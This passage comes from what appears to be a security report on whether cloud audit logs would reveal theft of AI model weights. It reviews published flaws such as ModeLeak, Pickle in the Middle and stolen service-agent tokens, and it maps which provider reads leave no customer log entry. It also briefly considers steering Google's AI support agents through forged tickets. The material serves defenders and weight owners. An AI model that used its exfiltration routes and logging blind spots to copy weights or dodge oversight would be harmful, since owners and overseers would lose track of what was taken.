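The reads could have exposed users' personal details, security policies, application permissions and recovery keys for encrypted disks. The audit entries for changes were misleading because they combined the impersonated administrator's sign-in address with Exchange's display name. Mollema calls this mismatch a "nice giveaway" for defenders who know about it, but to anyone else, the administrator would appear to have made the change. Exchange also used actor tokens legitimately to create certain groups for users, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack.

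Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft released a worldwide fix on 17 July. On 6 August it also stopped applications from using credentials stored in customers' directories to get actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, which left the tokens available only to Microsoft's internal services. Microsoft said it had found no abuse in its internal records. Customers can't check this for reads, because their own logs didn't record them. Mollema complains that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many of its services still use such tokens.

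Customers can now get a log of requests to Azure AD Graph. It first appeared in early 2026, according to *Azure AD Graph Activity Logs* by the security-software company Elastic, and customers have to select it separately even if they already export other Entra logs. Microsoft says the log includes the caller's address, the application, the user and the request. When Elastic ran a tool that surveys a whole directory, the log recorded about 2,000 calls in roughly a minute. But in May 2026 a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site said the log might produce no events even when switched on, so an owner should make a few test requests before relying on it.

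The flaw affected the directory, so an actor token for Azure AD Graph could not itself read a blob. But an attacker who controlled the directory could have reached the weights, because Global Administrators can grant themselves rights over the organisation's Azure subscriptions. The attacker could then have given an account permission to read the storage and downloaded the model.

Azure's activity log should have recorded the new permission, and the StorageRead log, if it was on, should have recorded the download's 10,000 reads. The entries would have correctly identified the account used, but the attacker might have created that account or taken it over from an employee. The trail would have started with the first change to the directory, so the owner would have had no record of how the attacker got in.

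## What has been read through service identities in published research?

In several published cases, including Mollema's work on actor tokens, researchers used a cloud provider's own identities to reach customers' data. Most of the other cases involve Google's AI services, and in two of them the researchers read trained model weights in their own test environments.

### Steering a service or stealing its token

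Writers on cloud security use "confused deputy" for two kinds of attack that leave different evidence. In one, the attacker asks a service to do something, and the service does it with its own permissions, as Hardy's compiler did. In the other, the attacker obtains a token, the temporary credential that a service presents with its requests, and uses it to send their own requests.

Shparaga and Hasson describe a low-level user who runs code on a Google-managed machine and takes the token of the service agent attached to it. They call this a confused-deputy attack. The attack doesn't fit Gallo's definition well, because the user performs the read under the service's name, while Gallo requires the deputy to perform it.

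Suppose an intruder takes the example model from a Google Cloud bucket with DATA_READ on. The evidence would differ roughly as follows:

| | The intruder steers the service | The intruder steals its token |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the 10,000 reads | The service | The intruder |
| Address in principalEmail | The service agent's | The service agent's |
| Network address | The service's | Possibly the intruder's own |
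| Request that explains the reads | A job, under the name of whoever submitted it | None, though an earlier entry may show how the intruder got the token |
| Files within reach | Those the service will fetch on request | Those that the agent's role and the token's scope allow |

An investigator who finds a service agent's address therefore can't be sure that the service made the request. A missing job is a better clue. The network address helps if the thief used the token on their own computer, but it would look less suspicious if they ran the download on the Google machine where they found the token.

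### A deputy that crossed between AWS customers

Developers use AWS AppSync to build the interfaces through which apps fetch data. AppSync reaches the data by assuming a role in the developer's account. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) describes how an attacker could make AppSync assume a role in someone else's account.

An attacker needed only an AWS account and the ARN of a role that trusted AppSync. AppSync should have refused roles from other accounts, much as iam:PassRole prevents customers from passing such roles to a service, but its check failed when a field name had unusual capitalisation.

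The stranger could then read anything the role could. Datadog's example is an imaginary event-planning company that loses its whole database this way. Model weights would have been at risk only if an AppSync role could read them, and few owners would have had a reason to allow that.

Datadog published part of the CloudTrail entry for the role assumption. Its main fields were these:

```
eventName:               AssumeRole
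userIdentity.type:       AWSService
userIdentity.invokedBy:  appsync.amazonaws.com
sourceIPAddress:         appsync.amazonaws.com
userAgent:               appsync.amazonaws.com
```

These fields identify the service but not the stranger's account, so the entry looks like one for normal use of AppSync. The entry dates from two years before AWS added the inScopeOf field, which might now identify the account. Datadog suggests looking for a burst of refused requests from AppSync, which could mean that someone is guessing what a role can do. Another warning sign is an action that the role has never performed before. An attacker who already knew the role and the resources could avoid both signs.

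The role in Datadog's example had no source condition, though one might have stopped the attack.

Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, and AWS fixed it five days later. AWS (2022) searched its logs back to the launch of AppSync and found related activity only between accounts the researcher owned. Datadog searched its own customers' logs and found no victims either. AWS could evidently identify the accounts on each side of a request, although the entry Datadog published doesn't show this.

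### Document AI and the missing check on the caller

Google uses a separate agent for each project, which makes this kind of attack between customers harder but does much less to stop a user from exceeding their permissions inside a project. *Transitive Access Abuse* (Traxler, 2024) shows this with Document AI, a Google service that extracts information from documents.

The deputy is the Document AI Core Service Agent, which Google automatically allows to read every bucket in the project. Document AI uses the user's own permissions to fetch a document for immediate processing, but it uses the service agent's permissions to fetch files submitted in a batch, without checking whether the user could have read them. The user also chooses the bucket that receives the results.

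In a project that already used Document AI, an attacker needed only permission to run a batch job. In a project that had never used it, an attacker with permission to enable services could turn it on, and Google would create its service agent and grant the agent its role. More than 25 of Google's predefined roles include permission to enable services.

Traxler says a flaw in Google's Document AI let users read any object in the project's storage. But Google built Document AI for documents, so it may not produce a usable copy of a 10-gigabyte weight file. Traxler doesn't report a test with model files.

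Traxler published no log entries. If DATA_READ logging was on, the owner should see the service agent reading the files. The log entry for writing the results would go to the project that owns the destination bucket, which could be the attacker's. If the owner's log also covers the batch request, that entry should contain the attacker's address.

Traxler reported the behaviour to Google in April 2024. In May Google refused a reward, blaming "insufficient or incorrect documentation". In June it marked the report as fixed, but Traxler found that the problem remained. Google reopened the report after debating whether the behaviour was intended. In September it paid $3,133.70 for a "bypass of significant security controls", an amount reduced because the attacker needs access to the victim's project. The behaviour was still there when Traxler published a week later. Traxler reports no attacks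 on customers.

### Dialogflow's tools

A flaw in Dialogflow, Google's platform for building chatbots, falls between steering a service and stealing its credentials. Its chatbots can call other programs, known as tools. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes how someone with permission to edit a tool could make Dialogflow send its service agent's ID token to an address of their choice. An ID token proves the caller's identity to the program that receives it.

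If the address belonged to one of the customer's own programs, Dialogflow was a confused deputy. Tenable found that an attacker could, through it, run programs on Cloud Run and Cloud Functions, two Google services that host customers' code, without permission to run them. If the address belonged to the attacker, the token itself would leak.

The advisory doesn't show anyone reading stored files. The flaw would have endangered weights if one of those programs could read them and send them back. *CVE-2025-12952 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a related flaw involving the agent's access token, a credential for Google's own services. A developer who could edit one chatbot's connections could use the token to manage resources elsewhere in the project.

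Tenable published no log entries. The program's own log would probably show the service agent as the caller, so to find the attacker, an investigator would need the entry for the tool's edit.

Google rated the flaw as high severity internally, paid a reward and marked the flaw as fixed in October 2025, four months after the report. Tenable calls the flaw critical in its summary, but on the same page it rates the risk as "Low" and reports no real attacks.

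### ModeLeak and the copies in Google's projects

*ModeLeak*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, is much closer to a theft of weights. It describes two flaws in Vertex AI, both of which let the researchers act under a service identity (The Hacker News, November 2024).

The first was in custom jobs, which run a customer's code to train or tune a model. With permission to create one, the researchers could act as Vertex AI's Custom Code agent, which could read and write every bucket in the project and read every BigQuery table. An employee who could start training jobs but had no access to the weights could have copied them this way.

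The second required someone to deploy a poisoned model, one that contains hostile code. An employee might unknowingly download one from a public collection. Google runs deployed models in a tenant project, which it owns and operates for the customer. The hostile code ran there under an account called custom-online-prediction.

This account had read-only access, which was enough to copy all the models deployed from the researchers' test project. These included the adapters of tuned language models, which are extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model. An attacker could therefore copy tuned models that Google's console did not let the customer export.

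An adapter needs its base model to work, so someone who stole only the adapter would not have a complete model. Unit 42 doesn't report copying the weights of Google's base models, but it says that someone with only the adapter could still learn something about the private data used for tuning.

Unit 42 does not show a customer log for either flaw. For the first flaw, DATA_READ logs should record the Custom Code agent's reads, and the Vertex AI log should identify who created the job. For the second, the owner's storage log would not cover the files because they were in Google's tenant project.

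Google fixed both flaws, and Unit 42 reports no attacks on customers.

### Service agents behind AI agents

Two teams used AI agents to obtain similar access in 2026. Vertex AI's Agent Engine runs customers' AI agents under the Reasoning Engine service agent by default. Shparaga and Hasson published in January, and Unit 42's *Double Agents* followed.

Unit 42 began with the ability to deploy an AI agent, while Shparaga and Hasson needed only permission to update an existing one. Both teams used code in the AI agent to take the service agent's token.

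Unit 42 could use that token to read every bucket in the customer's project, including any that contained weights. It also downloaded restricted Google container images (packages of ready-to-run software) containing the service's core code. In the tenant project, it found deployment files that revealed the name of another restricted Google bucket, but the token did not give access to it.

Shparaga and Hasson found another route, through Ray, a programming library that spreads work over many machines. A user with the "Vertex AI Viewer" role, which sounds read-only, could take full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster and from there get the token of the Custom Code agent, which Unit 42 had also used in *ModeLeak*. Google's earlier fix had apparently closed one way of reaching this agent without removing its broad access to storage.

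Outside storage, the token's scope prevented Shparaga and Hasson from changing permissions or obtaining credentials for other accounts, even though the agent's role included some of those powers.

Neither team published log entries for its storage reads. The owner would probably see a service agent reading buckets, which could look normal if the owner's AI agents or training jobs used those buckets. Unit 42 also used the log in its attack, learning where to find Google's restricted images from the entries for its own agent's deployment.

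Google said the services were "working as intended" but forwarded Shparaga and Hasson's report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account. Google has since changed the deployment process, and Unit 42 warns that its original code may no longer work. Neither team reports any real attacks.

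### Pickle in the Middle

In all the Google cases described so far, the attacker needed some access to the victim's project or had to get someone there to deploy a poisoned model. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a Unit 42 report, describes an attack that required only a separate Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public.

The weakness was in Google's Python library for Vertex AI. When a customer uploads a model, the library first copies the files to a staging bucket. If the customer hadn't named one, the affected versions built a predictable name from the project ID and region. These versions checked whether that bucket existed but not who owned it. An attacker could therefore create the bucket first and receive the victim's model.

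The attack did not work if the customer already had the default bucket in that region or specified a different bucket. Customers who were new to Vertex AI, or had just started using it in another region, were the most likely victims.

Hadad concentrates on the next stage, where the attacker replaces the model with a poisoned one. In the tests, the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to do this before Vertex AI's service agent collected the file. The service agent was then a confused deputy, because it used its authority to load the attacker's file into the victim's serving system. For an owner concerned mainly with theft, the loss had already occurred when the library put the weights in the attacker's bucket.

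Once the victim deployed it, the poisoned model could send the attacker a token for custom-online-prediction, the same type of account as in *ModeLeak*. Hadad used the token to read model files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its trained weights. Hadad doesn't explain why the account still had this access after Google fixed the *ModeLeak* flaws.

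The report contains no log from the victim's project. Cloud Storage would record the upload and the service agent's read in the attacker's project. It would record reads of the other models in Google's tenant project. The owner would have no storage log entry for either theft, and the Vertex AI log would show an employee uploading and deploying a model as usual. The attacker could also use the stolen token to read logs in the tenant project.

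Google received the report on 5 March 2026. A fix released on 31 March made the bucket's name unpredictable, and another on 15 April added a check on the bucket's owner. Both fixes are in the library, so customers need version 1.148.0 or later. Hadad doesn't mention a change to what the serving account can read. Unit 42 saw no real attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

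### A change that Cloud Logging did not record

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) returns to Dialogflow and describes a flaw in the part that runs developers' Python code. All the chatbots in a project that use such code share one environment, which Google runs. An attacker with permission to edit one chatbot's instructions could replace a system file and control the others.

The attacker could read customers' conversations and write replies that appeared to come from the chatbot. Varonis also obtained a token for a Google service account, but the account had few privileges. Varonis did not reach stored files, so its research isn't evidence that anyone could have taken model weights this way.

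It is more useful as evidence about logging. Cloud Logging did not record the replacement of the system file or the code that the attacker inserted. The attacker could also restore the chatbot's original settings while the changed file kept running, and Varonis calls detection "nearly impossible".

That may be slightly too strong, since Varonis also tells customers to search their logs for edits to a chatbot's instructions and for unusual users or addresses. An entry for the edit could identify the attacker's account without showing what they changed. But the search appears to look for DATA_WRITE entries, so it would work only if the customer had already switched them on. Failed requests may also contain error messages from the hostile code.

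The environment was outside the customer's VPC Service Controls perimeter and had open internet access, so the perimeter did not stop the code from sending out data it could already read.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Varonis says it knows of no real attacks before then.

### The dispute over default permissions

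Researchers and Google mostly agree about what the service agents can do, but disagree about whether customers should expect it. The fwd:cloudsec abstract for Traxler's talk disputes the "party line" that service agents' administrative powers are safe from abuse by someone in the project. Unit 42 calls the Reasoning Engine agent's default access excessive.

In Google's defense, broad automatic roles let a service work without a long set-up, and many of these attacks start with someone who already has access to the project. Permission to run code is powerful on any cloud. Customers can also choose a narrower account for many jobs and keep weights in a separate project.

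These points are weaker when a permission looks harmless. A customer may reasonably assume that a "Viewer" can't take control of a machine and then write to storage. Documentation helps an administrator who reads it before granting the role, but it doesn't change what people who already have the role can do. As Traxler told Google, a service can work as intended and still have serious security problems.

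Google has also treated similar behaviour in other services as a flaw. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Cloud Run* describes how Cloud Run's service agent would fetch private container images for users who could edit a Cloud Run program but had no access to the images themselves. Google changed the service to check the permissions of the person making the edit, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the fix to 28 January 2025. The fix would directly benefit an owner who packages weights inside an image.

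Document AI's batch jobs lack the same kind of check, so "working as intended" is a poor defence. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring PE to Cloud Run* describes another service agent that could run programs for a user who had no permission to run them.

Custom jobs and AI agents are harder to judge because they exist to run the customer's code, which must run under some identity. Checking the user once at the start wouldn't limit what the code did later, so a less powerful default identity is the better remedy.

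Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends a separate identity for each AI agent, but says that agents still use the shared service agent by default. *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, also from Google Cloud, lists what the new identity can access at first. The list includes the agent's own logs, sessions and memories, among other things, but not the customer's buckets. If storage logs record this identity, an investigator could tell which agent's identity made a read.

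### How far to trust the findings

Datadog, Vectra AI, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable, Varonis and XM Cyber (where Shparaga and Hasson work) all sell security products or services, and several of the reports end with an advertisement for one. The companies have an interest in making the flaws sound serious, and press coverage doesn't necessarily correct for this. For instance, Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) drew on a report that Varonis shared with the outlet before publication.

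The technical findings are more reliable than the claims about severity and how hard an attack is to detect. AWS reproduced the AppSync attack, and Google fixed or paid for most of the others. The claims about severity and detection deserve particular caution when the researchers show no log entries.

The evidence that nobody used these flaws also varies in strength. AWS searched its own records back to AppSync's launch. Unit 42 and Varonis could report only that they had seen no attacks or knew of none, which is much weaker evidence for flaws that left few traces in customers' logs. Google would have to search for reads inside a tenant project.

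## Which reads by the provider leave no entry in the customer's log?

A cloud provider can read stored weights in two ways that leave no entry in the owner's log. Its staff or software may reach the files through internal systems that bypass the interface customers and service identities use. Or the weights may be in an account that the provider runs, where any log entries go to the provider.

Google's Data Access log covers requests to Cloud Storage, such as those from a Vertex AI agent. But Cloud Storage is software on Google's machines, and Google has to maintain it. Moving an object off a failing disk, for example, means reading it, and a customer would not normally expect a log entry for that. Google has a separate log, Access Transparency, for access by its own staff.

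### What an Access Transparency entry contains

Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives a sample entry for access to an object in Cloud Storage. Its main fields are these:

```
principalJobTitle:                 Engineering
principalEmployingEntity:          Google LLC
principalOfficeCountry:            US
principalPhysicalLocationCountry:  CA
product:                           Cloud Storage
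reason type:                       CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT
reason detail:                     Case number: bar123
methodName:                        GoogleInternal.Read
resourceName:                      .../buckets/BUCKET_NAME/objects/foo123
```

An engineer whose desk is in the United States read the object while working from Canada because of a support case. The owner can compare the case number with its own support tickets, and a case that nobody opened would be a good reason to call Google. The entry identifies the product and the owner's object, but it describes the engineer without giving a name.

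Besides support, Google lists four reasons for access: its own maintenance and troubleshooting, legal demands, reviews for security or abuse, and responses to production alerts. Entries with the same justification share an event ID, so an investigator can group accesses by several engineers who worked on one case.

The log is less useful for measuring how much data was taken. Since November 2025, entries have included the type of permission behind the access, but Google warns that DATA_READ in these entries means only that the person could have reached customer data. No field gives the number of bytes read, so an entry for one of the example model's 100 files wouldn't show whether the engineer copied all 10 gigabytes. Azure's StorageRead log, by contrast, would give the range and size of an ordinary read.

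Customers must enable Access Transparency for their organisation, and reading the log requires a special role. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Cloud Storage with no exceptions. Coverage of AI services is more recent. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes* date general support for Vertex AI model tuning to 31 October 2025, so an empty log from before then is weak evidence that nobody at Google looked at a tuning job.

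A related feature, Access Approval, lets the customer refuse access in advance. Engineers can still get in without approval during an outage, but Google Cloud (2025) states that supported services write Access Transparency entries for this access.

### AI support agents

Google now uses AI agents for some support work. By July 2026, Google Cloud had added a rule for reading their log entries. If the job title is "Support Agent", the actor is an AI and both country fields contain "??". The release notes up to 22 July 2026 don't record when this began.

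Google logs these agents much as it logs employees, which is better for customers than treating the agents as automated systems, which leave no entries. An investigator should check the job title in an entry, because a location of "??" can mean either an agent or a human employee whose location Google doesn't have.

The entry has no field for the employee, if any, who started the agent. The case number may lead back to the customer's own request, which helps if the request was genuine. An intruder who can open support tickets in the customer's name might try to turn the agent into a confused deputy by asking it to look at files the case doesn't require. How far this would work depends on what Google lets the agent read.

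### What Access Transparency leaves out

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five situations in which Google writes no entry:

| Situation | Consequence for an owner of weights |
|---|---|
| The law forbids Google to tell the customer | A government could obtain the weights without the owner learning of it from this log |
| The customer's own access policy lets Google staff in | The record goes to Cloud Audit Logs instead, if the customer has switched on the right part |
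| The access doesn't target customer data, as when staff look up an average record size across many customers | Little risk |
| The content is a public identifier, such as a bucket name | The name might help a thief find the weights, but it reveals none of them |
| Google's standard automated systems and code make the access | Software can read whole files without an entry |

Automated access is the largest gap in the log for stored weights. Google justifies it with "code authorization", a check that the job comes from production code that has a verified owner and has passed a security and privacy review by more than one party. Google Cloud (2020) already described the log as covering "manual targeted accesses" by administrators.

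Service agents are automated too, but their reads go through Cloud Storage's ordinary interface and appear in the Data Access log if it is on. An automated read is missing from both logs only when it bypasses that interface.

In Vertex AI, Google Cloud also excludes custom containers used to serve predictions from custom-trained models. A custom container is a package of the customer's own serving software, and an owner with an unusual model may well need one. Google also excludes AutoML's forecasting resources, some other components, and custom containers used with Vertex Explainable AI, which helps explain a model's predictions.

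Whether Access Transparency logs a Google engineer's access to the weights can therefore depend on where the engineer gets them. There should be an entry if the engineer opened the example model in its bucket, but there might not be one if the engineer got the weights from a machine serving them in a custom container.

### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

Microsoft's main control works before the access rather than after it. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* says that its engineers' service accounts have no standing access to customer content, so an engineer who needs some must ask for temporary permission. With Customer Lockbox for Azure, the customer has a say in that request. According to Microsoft, it works roughly like this:

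1. An engineer who can't solve a problem with the usual tools asks an internal system for higher permissions.
2. The system checks the scope of the request and how the engineer signed in. It may also ask a manager at Microsoft to approve.
3. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer's approvers get an email.
4. They have four days to approve or deny the request, after which it expires.
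5. Approval gives the engineer access for the period stated in the request.

Customer Lockbox covers Azure Storage. The customer needs at least a Developer support plan, and a Global Administrator has to turn the feature on.

The resulting log entries show that someone created, approved or denied a request, or that it expired. They appear in Azure's activity log for a subscription and in Entra's audit log for a whole directory. Microsoft lists no entry for the reads that follow an approval. If an owner approved access to the storage account that contains the example model, an investigator could find the approval in the log but couldn't tell from it whether the engineer opened a single configuration file or downloaded the terabyte.

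Microsoft staff can access customer data without a Lockbox request in three cases. The first is an emergency, including the investigation of a security incident. Microsoft says such emergencies are rare and usually don't require customer data. Second, an engineer may see customer data by accident, for instance while capturing network traffic to diagnose a fault. The third case is a legal demand. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysts' report, lists the same three exceptions.

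Lockbox also starts with an engineer's request, so software that runs on its own schedule would not trigger it. This leaves a gap for automation similar to Google's, although Microsoft doesn't describe it as an exclusion.

Microsoft has developed other records for customers with stricter needs. Microsoft's *Transparency logs (preview)* describes a log that shows government customers when engineers used the internal system to reach the customers' resources. Techzine's *Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty isn't all it's cracked up to be* objected that Microsoft had not promised that these logs would report every access. Microsoft has also announced Data Guardian for Europe. Staff who live in Europe would approve and monitor engineers' remote access, and a tamper-evident ledger would record each access. In May 2026 Microsoft still marked Data Guardian "Coming soon".

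### AWS's statements on operator access

AWS relies more on the claim that many of its core systems give its operators no technical means to reach customer data. It names the Key Management Service, EC2, Lambda, Wickr (a messaging service) and the Elastic Kubernetes Service, which runs packaged software. It doesn't name S3. AWS introduces the list with "including", so S3 may have similar protection, but an owner can't rely on the statement for weights in an S3 bucket.

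The claim about EC2 depends on the Nitro System, the hardware and software that run AWS's virtual machines. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro host, read a virtual machine's memory or access customer data on its encrypted disks. Staff who maintain the host can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives them that data. So AWS makes a stronger public promise about weights on a virtual machine's encrypted disk than about the same weights in S3.

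AWS says it tightly limits permissions on its other systems and monitors them closely. It also says it can use its internal logs to trace every action by an operator to a real person, which is more specific than the job family in Google's entries. But those logs belong to AWS, and customers see a narrower set of events in CloudTrail: the use of the special roles that AWS support staff work through and the requests that services make on a customer's behalf.

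AWS also says that no master key lets one of its services reach a customer's resources in another service without the customer's "implicit authorization". That term is broad and seems to cover EC2's copying of disks after a CreateImage request. In Security Risk Advisors' test, CloudTrail did not log that copying separately.

AWS prohibits remote access by its staff unless the customer requests it, or it is necessary to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law. The fraud exception would be pointless if staff could not access any service, so they must be able to access at least some.

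The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Google Cloud | Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer refuse staff access in advance? | Yes, with Access Approval, except in emergencies | Yes, with Customer Lockbox, except in emergencies | The customer can disable the support roles |
| What does the customer's log show of staff access? | The object, the reason and a description of the employee | The request and the customer's decision | Use of the support roles |
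| Does it show automated reads beneath the customer interface? | No, by a stated exclusion | Lockbox doesn't cover them | AWS describes no such log |

### The providers' case

Providers have good reasons to leave routine automation out of customers' logs. Much of the argument is that they check the software before it runs. Google uses Binary Authorization for Borg to make sure people review and approve production code before it is deployed. According to Google Cloud, this makes it harder for one employee, or someone who has taken over one employee's account, to write a program that reads customer data.

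Google also restricts who can start a job under a given internal identity, usually to the engineers who run that service. If unreviewed code runs in a privileged environment, an internal "deployment integrity" log should record the exception, and a central security team watches for such exceptions. Google says its authentication distinguishes actions by people, by services and by people impersonating services.

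Outside auditors check some of this. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* refers customers to the company's SOC 2 Type II report, an accountants' assessment of its controls, which they can download from their AWS console. Microsoft says SOC 2 audits cover its controls on staff access to its main online services. Google also uses independent auditors.

The evidence on Nitro is more specific. According to Redford's *Public Report* (2023), AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's architecture against AWS's claims. AWS quotes the firm's conclusion that, "as a matter of design", it found no gaps that would compromise those claims. AWS paid for the review, which covered only the design and doesn't establish that every machine matches it. The review is still considerably better evidence than an unsupported promise. AWS (2026) says its service terms include the restrictions on operators,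 making them legally binding.

Log volume is another practical objection to logging these reads, though Google's stated reason for the exclusion is its review of code. Suppose a storage system checks every object for damage once a day, reading it in 1-megabyte pieces and writing a 2-kilobyte log entry for each piece. The example model would produce a million entries a day, or 2 gigabytes. A customer with 10 petabytes of files would get 10 billion entries a day, or 20 terabytes, nearly all of them about healthy disks. Few customers would want to pay for that, and a theft would be hard to find among the entries.

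The provider can also interpret such entries better, because it knows which disks were failing and which internal jobs should have been running.

### The customer's case

Code review establishes which program is running, but not whether the person directing it has a proper reason. Hardy's compiler ran the code its programmers had approved, and it still overwrote the billing file. Similarly, an internal program that moves objects between data centres could be correct and fully reviewed, and somebody with internal credentials could still tell it to send 100 particular objects to the wrong place.

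An attacker might also steal the credentials that such a program uses. Google says several jobs may share one internal identity, so the identity alone wouldn't distinguish the attacker's requests from ordinary ones.

Read literally, Google's exclusion for standard automated systems shouldn't cover a person who misuses a system's credentials. Access Transparency should therefore contain an entry, but only if Google's systems detect that a person is behind the requests. If they don't, the owner sees the same empty log as on a normal day.

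Owners have no independent way to check whether the provider has read their data. Google Cloud stated in 2020 that the deployment integrity log was "Not visible to customers", and its 2025 description still calls the log internal. An audit report can give an owner confidence in the provider's controls, but it doesn't show whether someone read a particular bucket on a given day. Binary Authorization is described only as reducing the chance that someone can act alone, and two employees working together, or one employee with a stolen account, are harder to stop.

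After Mollema found the flaw in Entra, customers had only Microsoft's word that nobody had abused it. AWS's search after the AppSync flaw is more encouraging, because it suggests that a provider's internal records can be good. But the owner of the weights still depends on someone at the provider to notice a problem, investigate it and report the result.

The providers seem to have a stronger case that they prevent misuse than that they can prove to an owner that none took place. A summary log would help with proof without producing billions of entries. One line a day could give the internal service, the bucket and the number of bytes read. AWS already does something similar for S3 Tables maintenance, writing one record per job. With such a log, an owner might notice a thief copying a terabyte from a rarely read bucket, but could still miss one who stayed within the usual amount of maintenance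 traffic.

### When the weights are in Bedrock's account

A developer that sells its model through a cloud may have to hand over a copy. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, when a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of its "inference and training software" in the Model Deployment Account for that developer. AWS doesn't mention the weights separately, but the copy presumably includes them, because Bedrock can't run the model without them. The developer can't access that account or see Bedrock's logs.

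If AWS copied the example model from the developer's own S3 bucket while data events were turned on, CloudTrail could record that first copy for the developer. AWS's public description includes no log that would show developers later reads inside the deployment account, although a private contract could provide one.

Who can enter these accounts depends partly on Mantle, the newer software that Bedrock uses to run models. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS has removed the usual ways for an operator to sign in to the machines, including remote command lines and serial consoles. AWS can deploy a software update only if it has a valid signature. The services that handle model weights also use attestation, which means they produce signed measurements from a security chip that can show what software a machine has started.

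These protections are substantial, and some should help the developer. For example, if nobody can sign in to a machine, nobody can copy the weights from it that way. But AWS's promise covers customer data, such as prompts and the model's answers, and doesn't extend to the storage from which the machines load the weights. AWS also doesn't say that developers receive the attestation results, which would at least let them check what software was handling their model.

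Someone could also steal the weights through approved software. A signature shows that AWS authorised a program, but the program still has to read all the weights to run the model.

### Google's and Microsoft's model platforms

Less is public about how Google and Microsoft hold other developers' models. *ModeLeak* showed that Google's customers are in a partly similar position, because their storage logs don't cover the tenant projects where Vertex AI runs their deployed models.

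Access Transparency doesn't clearly help an outside developer. Google Cloud ties each log entry to the project that contains the resource. If Google keeps a developer's weights in one of Google's own projects, the developer would need Google to pass the entry on to see it. Google's public material on Access Transparency for Vertex AI covers customers' content but doesn't discuss weights that another company supplies for Google to offer.

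Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, raises the same difficulty. Microsoft lists Azure AI Services and "OpenAI" among the services that Customer Lockbox supports, but Lockbox sends its approval requests to the administrators of the affected subscription or directory. When a company uses a model through Azure, those are the company's own administrators, and the data in question is the company's. If the weights were in a subscription that Microsoft runs, the approvers would be at Microsoft, so the listing doesn't mean that OpenAI can approve access to its weights.

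Developers may still have such logs. A developer with valuable weights could negotiate reports of access, its own inspectors or a right to refuse requests, and the contract might never become public. The standard features don't provide these things, and there is no good public evidence on who may enter the accounts where Google and Microsoft keep other developers' weights.

A list of sales channels doesn't show where a model's weights are either. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra names Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock as ways to use the model, but it doesn't show whether each cloud runs the model from a copy in its own account or passes customers' requests to machines elsewhere.

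### Records of model use

Providers do keep detailed records of how people use hosted models, and it is easy to confuse these with records of who read the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out what Bedrock retains for some models:

| Models | What AWS keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, apart from four gpt-oss models | Prompts and answers that an automated classifier has flagged | Up to 30 days |
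| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

Some customers can get exemptions. AWS staff may review flagged traffic for the two Claude models, which is a stated exception to the rule against operator access. AWS doesn't share the retained material with the developers.

A record of prompts and answers would be of little use for tracing a copy of the weights, because someone who copies the files from storage sends the model no prompt and gets no answer. The record could look normal during the theft. It is also a poor guide to legitimate reads, since a machine can load the weights once and then answer prompts for days.

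Finding an unexplained copy would require a log of reads from the storage and a record of when machines started and loaded the model. If there were 20 machine starts and 21 full reads of the example model, one read would be unexplained. In a Bedrock deployment account, AWS could compare the two records, but the developer could not.

It is also unclear whether the general promises about customer data protect a developer in this position. AWS defines customer content as material that a customer transfers to it in connection with the customer's account, and Google defines customer data similarly. These definitions easily cover weights in the owner's own bucket, but they may not cover weights that a developer delivers under a separate agreement so that the provider can sell access to them. If they don't, the developer's rights would depend on that agreement.

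## Can encryption-key logs show who read the weights?

Encrypting stored weights can create a second record of a read. If the owner uses a key from the cloud's key service, the storage service has to call the key service before it can return a readable file, and the key service keeps its own log. On AWS this log is on by default, so it may hold evidence even if the owner never turned on the storage service's log of reads. The key log is better evidence that somebody unlocked the weights than of who did.

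### How envelope encryption works

Clouds normally protect stored files with two keys, a method called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside the key service. When an owner uploads a file to S3 under a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), the following happens, according to AWS:

1. S3 asks KMS for a data key.
2. KMS creates one and returns two copies, one in plain form and one that it has encrypted under the master key.
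3. S3 encrypts the file with the plain copy, then removes that copy from memory as soon as possible.
4. S3 stores the encrypted copy of the data key with the file.

Reading the file reverses the process:

1. S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS in a request called Decrypt.
2. KMS decrypts the data key with the master key and returns it in plain form.
3. S3 decrypts the file with it, returns the file to the reader, and again removes the plain key from memory.

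The Decrypt request leaves the second record, in the key log. The file never passes through KMS, so this log can't show how much of it the reader received. But it could cover access that the storage log doesn't record. Somebody inside AWS who copied encrypted files straight from S3's disks would still need KMS to decrypt the data keys before they could read the files.

### The owner's keys and the provider's keys

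S3 has automatically encrypted every new object since 5 January 2023. By default, though, it uses keys that S3 manages, and the owner gets no log of their use. An owner who wants one has to choose a KMS key, and AWS has three kinds:

| Kind of key | Who controls its policy | Can the customer see its use in CloudTrail? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer managed key | The customer | Yes |
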